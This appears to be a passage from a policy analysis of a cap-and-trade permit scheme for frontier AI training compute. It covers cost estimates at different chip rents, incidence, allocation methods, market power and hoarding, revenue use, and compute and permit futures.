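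According to Al Bayan, the rent for an H100 fell from $8 an hour in early 2024 to less than $2 in late 2025. The table shows what the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost at these rents.

| H100 rent per hour | Chips for the run | Added by permits at $100 million | Added by permits at $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $0.8 billion | 61% | 91% |
| $2.77 | $1.1 billion | 44% | 66% |
| $8.00 | $3.3 billion | 15% | 23% |

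These percentages may be too low for the largest developers. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) mainly counted the wear on a developer's own chips plus electricity, and expected rental prices to overstate what leading developers pay. But chips are only part of the cost of a model. Staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29 to 49% of development cost in four older models that the paper examines in detail. If that still holds, permits that add 44% to the compute bill add 22 to 31% to the total development cost.

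Experiments would add much more to the cost. If final runs take about 18% of a company's research FLOP, as in the rough calculation for OpenAI in 2024, a company that trains this model would need about 28 permits in all. Those would cost $2.8 billion at the normal price and $4.2 billion at the ceiling. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, permits at the ceiling would cost about 8% of revenue in all, and 1.5% for the final run alone. A start-up with revenue of $500 million could not pay for even the final run's permits at the ceiling without raising money from investors.

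The cost of permits relative to chips could also change quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so the cost per FLOP fell by roughly 40% a year. If that trend resumed, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost only $49 million after three years. A price ceiling that rose by half each year would by then have reached $506 million for the same run, about ten times as much. Such a ceiling would keep total compute close to the cap, but it would make the permits by far the most expensive thing a developer buys for a run. Chip rents rose in 2026, so these figures are not a forecast.

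### Who bears the cost

Developers pay for permits, but part of the cost can fall on the companies that own the chips. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so the number of chips is nearly fixed in the short run. When a cap limits training, owners will rent the chips it frees up out for inference instead, and they have to lower the rent to find enough customers.

Suppose the existing chips can perform 400 units of work a year, each of 10^26 FLOP, at a rent of $230 million per unit. Without a cap, developers use about 133 units for training, as in the main example, and the other 267 are used for inference, to serve customers. A cap of 100 permits moves 33 units from training to inference. If the rent has to fall by $0.6 million for each unit moved, it settles at about $210 million.

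The earlier examples arrived at a permit price of $100 million by holding chip rents constant. A developer would pay up to $330 million for the hundredth unit of training, including the chips. When the chips cost $20 million less, developers will bid $20 million more for the permit, raising its price to $120 million.

| Group | Gain or loss in a year, with an auction |
|---|---|
| Developers | Lose $11.7 billion |
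| Chip owners | Lose $8 billion |
| Buyers of inference | Gain $5.7 billion |
| Government | Gains $12 billion |
| Total, before counting any harm avoided | Loses $2 billion |

A company that owns data centres and trains its own models belongs in the first two rows. If the government gave the permits away, developers as a group would have a net gain of about $0.3 billion, at the chip owners' expense. The cartel objection to free permits therefore has some force even if developers gain nothing from weaker competition.

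Over several years, NVIDIA and its suppliers would make fewer chips until the rent covered the cost of production again. If the cost per chip did not depend on volume, the rent would return to $230 million and the permit price to $100 million, and developers would bear the whole cost of the scheme except for NVIDIA's lost sales.

Permits would hurt customers later, by making the next model late or less capable than it would have been, rather than by directly raising prices. Once a model exists, its developer cannot recover what it spent on permits by charging more than competitors do, and cheaper inference lets it charge less. Cheap inference also lowers the cost of running AI agents that do research, which is another reason to require permits for those agents.

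### Free permits, auctions and set-asides

Bornstein and Bedi want a permit market to help academics and small companies compete. Whether it does will depend largely on how the government hands out the permits. Suppose an established developer uses 25 permits and a newcomer with no record of training uses two. The chip rent is constant again, so a permit costs $100 million.

| Allocation | Established developer pays | Newcomer pays | Government collects |
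|---|---|---|---|
| Free, by past use | Nothing | $200 million | Nothing |
| Auction | $2.5 billion | $200 million | $10 billion |
| Auction of 95 permits, with 5 free for newcomers and universities | $2.9 billion | Nothing | $10.9 billion |

A developer that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. But free permits still give the established developer an asset worth $2.5 billion, while the newcomer has to borrow to buy permits, and lenders will charge it more. Carbon markets give out free permits partly to stop factories from moving abroad, and Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU, China, California and South Korea as examples. A law that required permits for any large model sold in the country would weaken that reason for giving them out free.

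The set-aside can increase the government's revenue. If universities and newcomers would not otherwise have bought the five permits, the other buyers compete for the remaining 95, and the price rises from $100 million to $115 million. The government sells 5% fewer permits at a 15% higher price, so its revenue increases. If the recipients would have bought permits anyway, the price stays at $100 million and the government loses $500 million.

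A university with a free permit would still need about $229 million to rent enough H100s to use it, so its obvious choice is to sell the permit. If the law allows resale, the set-aside becomes a cash grant. If it forbids resale, an established developer can offer a university the chips in return for the results. Bornstein and Bedi describe other barriers to newcomers. They estimate that a company with OpenAI's traffic needs at least 120,000 H100s, worth $3.6 billion, for inference alone, and they add that nearly 70% of people who completed AI doctorates in 2023 went to work in industry. Spending auction revenue on computing time for universities would probably help them more than free permits.

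### Whether a size threshold is enough

Most universities would never need a permit if small training runs were exempt. At October 2026 rental prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $23 million, so a laboratory with $1 million to spend on chips could buy less than a twentieth of that compute. Heim and Koessler count this among the advantages of compute thresholds, because training compute rises with cost and a threshold therefore applies to the developers with the most money.

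They also warn that the advantage fades as chips get cheaper and methods improve, because more developers with modest resources reach any given threshold. If the cost per FLOP fell by 40% a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $5 million after three years. Raising the threshold would spare these developers, but it would also exempt increasingly capable models. The regulator also may not know how many developers a low threshold covers. Epoch AI counts only notable models with published or estimated training compute, and it thinks the real number of models above a threshold far below the frontier could easily be four times its projection.

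A threshold does not help medium-sized companies that are trying to catch up. A start-up with $500 million for a training run could rent enough chips for 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP without permits, but only 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP if it also had to buy permits at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. Exempting each company's first 10^25 FLOP a year would avoid a sudden charge at the threshold, but it would save this start-up only $10 million. How permits are traded matters more to such companies than the exemption does.

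### Market power

A permit market for training might have only five or six serious buyers, and if one company used 28 permits around a single model, it would hold more than a quarter of the cap. Robert Hahn's *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984) models a market in which one large firm can influence the permit price while all the others take it as given. The total cost of meeting the cap is lowest only if the large firm starts with exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market. If it starts with more, it acts as a monopolist and sells too few, and if it starts with fewer, it buys too few in order to keep the price down.

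We can estimate the size of the effect by splitting the demand for permits in the main example into two equal halves, one from a large developer and the other from many small ones. Each half values its qth permit at $(400 − 6q) million. In a competitive market, each half would use 50 permits at a price of $100 million per permit.

Suppose the government gives the large developer 80 free permits because of its past training, and gives the small developers 20. In a competitive market, the large developer would sell 30 permits. But each extra sale lowers the price it gets for all the others, so it sells only 20. The price is then $160 million per permit, although the last permit the large developer keeps is worth only $40 million to it. Moving permits from the large developer to the small ones until both valued them equally would create another $600 million of value.

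| How the 100 permits are issued | Permit price | Used by the large developer | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 free to the large developer | $160 million | 60 | $600 million |
| The same, with a hard ceiling of $150 million | $150 million | 58.3 | $417 million |
| 50 free to the large developer | $100 million | 50 | None |
| 20 free to the large developer | $40 million | 40 | $600 million |
| Auction without a floor | $0 | 33.3 | $1.7 billion |
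| Auction with a floor of $60 million | $60 million | 43.3 | $267 million |

In an auction no developer starts with permits, so the large developer is always a buyer. If it bids for 33 permits instead of 50, the small developers get more permits than they value highly, and the price falls to zero. The price reaches exactly zero because of the numbers chosen here, and several large bidders would each have less power than one. Still, the example gives a reason for a price floor other than weak demand. Once the price has fallen to a floor of $60 million, the large developer gains nothing by holding back more bids, and the government raises $6 billion instead of nothing.

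The ceiling similarly limits what a large seller can charge. Small developers could buy permits from the independent body at $150 million, so the large developer has nothing to gain by asking for more. In the second row of the table, the ceiling has this effect without the body having to sell any extra permits.

### Hoarding to shut out rivals

Hahn's large firm considers only what it pays and earns in the permit market, but AI developers also compete for customers. *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder, 1989) adds competition between firms, which may push up the permit price to raise their rivals' costs. For a seller of permits, this motive adds to the monopoly motive and makes the distortion worse. For a buyer, the motive to save money by buying fewer permits conflicts with the motive to hurt rivals by buying more, so the result may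 be closer to a competitive market.

Suppose the large developer buys ten permits more than it needs and leaves them unused. The small developers now have 40 instead of 50, and the price rises to $160 million. If the government auctions the permits, the large developer pays $9.6 billion for 60 instead of $5 billion for 50, so each permit it keeps from its rivals costs it $460 million. If it had received its usual 50 for free, it would buy only the other ten, at $160 million each, so auctions make hoarding nearly three times as expensive.

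The company can recover some of the money by using the extra permits for training, where they are worth $700 million to it. That would also be harder to prosecute, because a company that trains more than is profitable looks much like one that expects its next model to do very well.

Under a hard ceiling of $150 million per permit, the small developers never fall below 41.7 permits, however many the large one buys. A soft ceiling protects them less, because the large developer could also buy the reserve. If the reserve held ten permits, buying it would cost another $1.5 billion at the ceiling price. The law could keep the reserve for developers that hold few permits.

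A limit on holdings addresses hoarding more directly but is hard to set in a market this small. In the example, a limit of 50 permits would stop the hoarding without affecting ordinary use. A limit of 30 would also stop the large developer from training as much as it would in a competitive market, and 20 permits would go to less valuable uses. The body would have to count permits that subsidiaries, partners and cloud companies hold on a developer's behalf. Two developers could also each hoard up to the limit.

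Expiry dates make hoarding more expensive over time. If developers can bank permits freely, the hoarder can use or sell its ten permits the following year, and shutting out rivals may cost it little more than the interest. If permits expire after a year, it loses $1.6 billion in idle permits and has to buy new ones to keep rivals out. One-year permits could cause shortages like RECLAIM's, so two-year permits might be a better compromise. The body could also adapt the refundable deposit, which Bornstein and Bedi mention. A deposit of $50 million per permit, returned when the developer surrenders or sells the permit, would add $500 million to the cost of letting ten permits lapse.

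None of these rules helps much if all the large developers prefer a market with little trading and low bids. The defences against that are the price floor and ordinary antitrust law.

### What to do with the revenue

The 100 permits in the main example raise $10 billion at auction. In the other cases worked out earlier, with no banking and constant chip rents, annual revenue ranges from $5.4 billion when demand is weak to $17.5 billion under a hard ceiling when demand is strong. A government that hired permanent staff because revenue was high one year could be short of money the next.

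A broad tax on capital would suit redistribution far better than a permit auction. The auction's $10 billion would come to only $29 for each of about 340 million Americans. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that taxing capital, including compute, and paying everyone an equal share of the proceeds reduces income inequality. It also finds that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy, and recommends tying payments to the amount of capital or the income from it. Revenue from a falling cap isn't tied to either, and grows only if the permit price rises faster than the number of permits falls. Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* cites estimates that compute provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, so the auction would collect only about 1 or 2% of that value.

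According to the same paper, returning the money to the industry carries a risk, because a capital tax has the opposite effect on inequality if the government spends the revenue on AI subsidies.

The use that the World Economic Forum article proposes, auditing in countries that lack the capacity for it, would cost much less. Twenty national offices with $5 million a year each would cost 1% of the revenue. The article also suggests that countries recognise each other's audits, which would give developers a reason to want competent auditors abroad. Taxpayers in the country that runs the auction may ask why they should pay for audits elsewhere. One reason is that a developer who wanted to train without permits would go where nobody can check.

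That leaves most of the money for safety research, which best fits the scheme's purpose. Unless the law exempts safety work, compute for it also becomes more expensive, which can make a race more dangerous in the model by Jensen and colleagues. At $229 million per 10^26 FLOP, half of the revenue would rent chips for 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than a fifth of what the cap allows for training. The government could buy that compute within a year, but training enough researchers to use it well would take longer. It might do better to spread the spending over several years, which would also smooth out the swings in revenue.

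### Chip rents and futures

Chip rents already jump without permits. In May 2026 the news site Semafor reported that the rent for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, had doubled since February. The rent for the older H100 had risen 63% in a month, according to the data company Ornn. For the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an increase in rent from $2 to $8 would add $2.5 billion, more than three times the highest possible permit bill.

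Companies that want protection from such swings usually use futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. In August CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced two contracts based on the rent of H100s and B200s, to start trading on 5 October. Each represents a month's rent and uses an index compiled by the data company Silicon Data. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, is working with Ornn on a rival product, and a smaller exchange, Architect, plans its own.

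By mid-November, none of them had approval to start trading. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator, held a public consultation from 19 August to 20 October and received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan (2026), *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). It also extended its review of CME's contracts by 45 days. On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, provided no other regulated exchange lists a similar contract in the meantime, so trading is unlikely before early 2027 (金融界 (2026), *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*). CME's chief executive has complained of double standards, because the prediction market Kalshi already lets people bet on the price of compute (Bautzer (2026), *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

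The regulator's main worry is the index. Large companies rent chips under private contracts, so the indexes rely on smaller cloud companies and short rentals, where a few trades can move the price. The head of Compute Desk told the CFTC that somebody would very probably manipulate an index built this way. He has a stake in the criticism because his company compiles the competing index that Architect uses. But a finance professor at Columbia raised a similar concern about related companies trading with each other.

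If the contracts do start, a developer could use them to lock in most of its chip costs. Suppose it needs 413 million H100-hours next year and buys futures at $2.77 an hour. If the rent rises to $4, its run costs $508 million more and the futures pay it about the same amount. The match is never exact, because a company's own rent can move differently from the index, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. Transformer also cites a Silicon Data finding that the performance of rented chips of this kind varies by as much as 38%. The developer also needs cash during the year, because if the rent fell to $2, it would owe $318 million on the futures well before it saved that amount on chips.

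Chip futures would do little to protect developers from rising permit prices. When the cap is binding, developers cannot train more even if training becomes more profitable, so a better training method raises the permit price but not the demand for chips, unless the body sells extra permits at the ceiling. A tighter cap is worse for a developer with chip futures. In the example of who bears the cost, the permit price rose by $20 million because the chip rent fell by the same amount. A developer that had fixed its rent in advance would pay more for permits without benefiting from the lower rent.

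A developer would need futures on the permits themselves. These would be easier to define than compute futures, since every permit covers the same number of FLOP and the auction price is public. A permit can also keep its value until the following year if the law allows banking, unlike an idle hour on a chip. Finding sellers for the futures would be difficult, because nearly all developers would want protection against a price rise, while the government would gain from one. The government could offer that protection by auctioning some permits for later years in advance, as California does for carbon.

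A hard ceiling already provides some protection against price rises for free. If the ceiling is $150 million per permit, a developer that needs five permits and expects to pay $100 million each can lose at most $250 million to a price rise. Futures would cover the remaining financial risk, but under a soft ceiling with an empty reserve, a cash-settled contract would pay the developer without giving it the right to train. Futures also wouldn't protect the developer for long against a legislature that changed the cap. CME's planned compute contracts extend only 36 months, and permit futures might have similar limits.

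Permit futures could also make hoarding profitable. A developer that held futures on 30 permits and then hoarded permits until the price of each rose by $50 million would earn $1.5 billion on the contracts. The limit on holdings would therefore have to count futures along with permits. But the futures might never be listed, because American law lets exchanges list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate, and a market with half a dozen buyers might not qualify.
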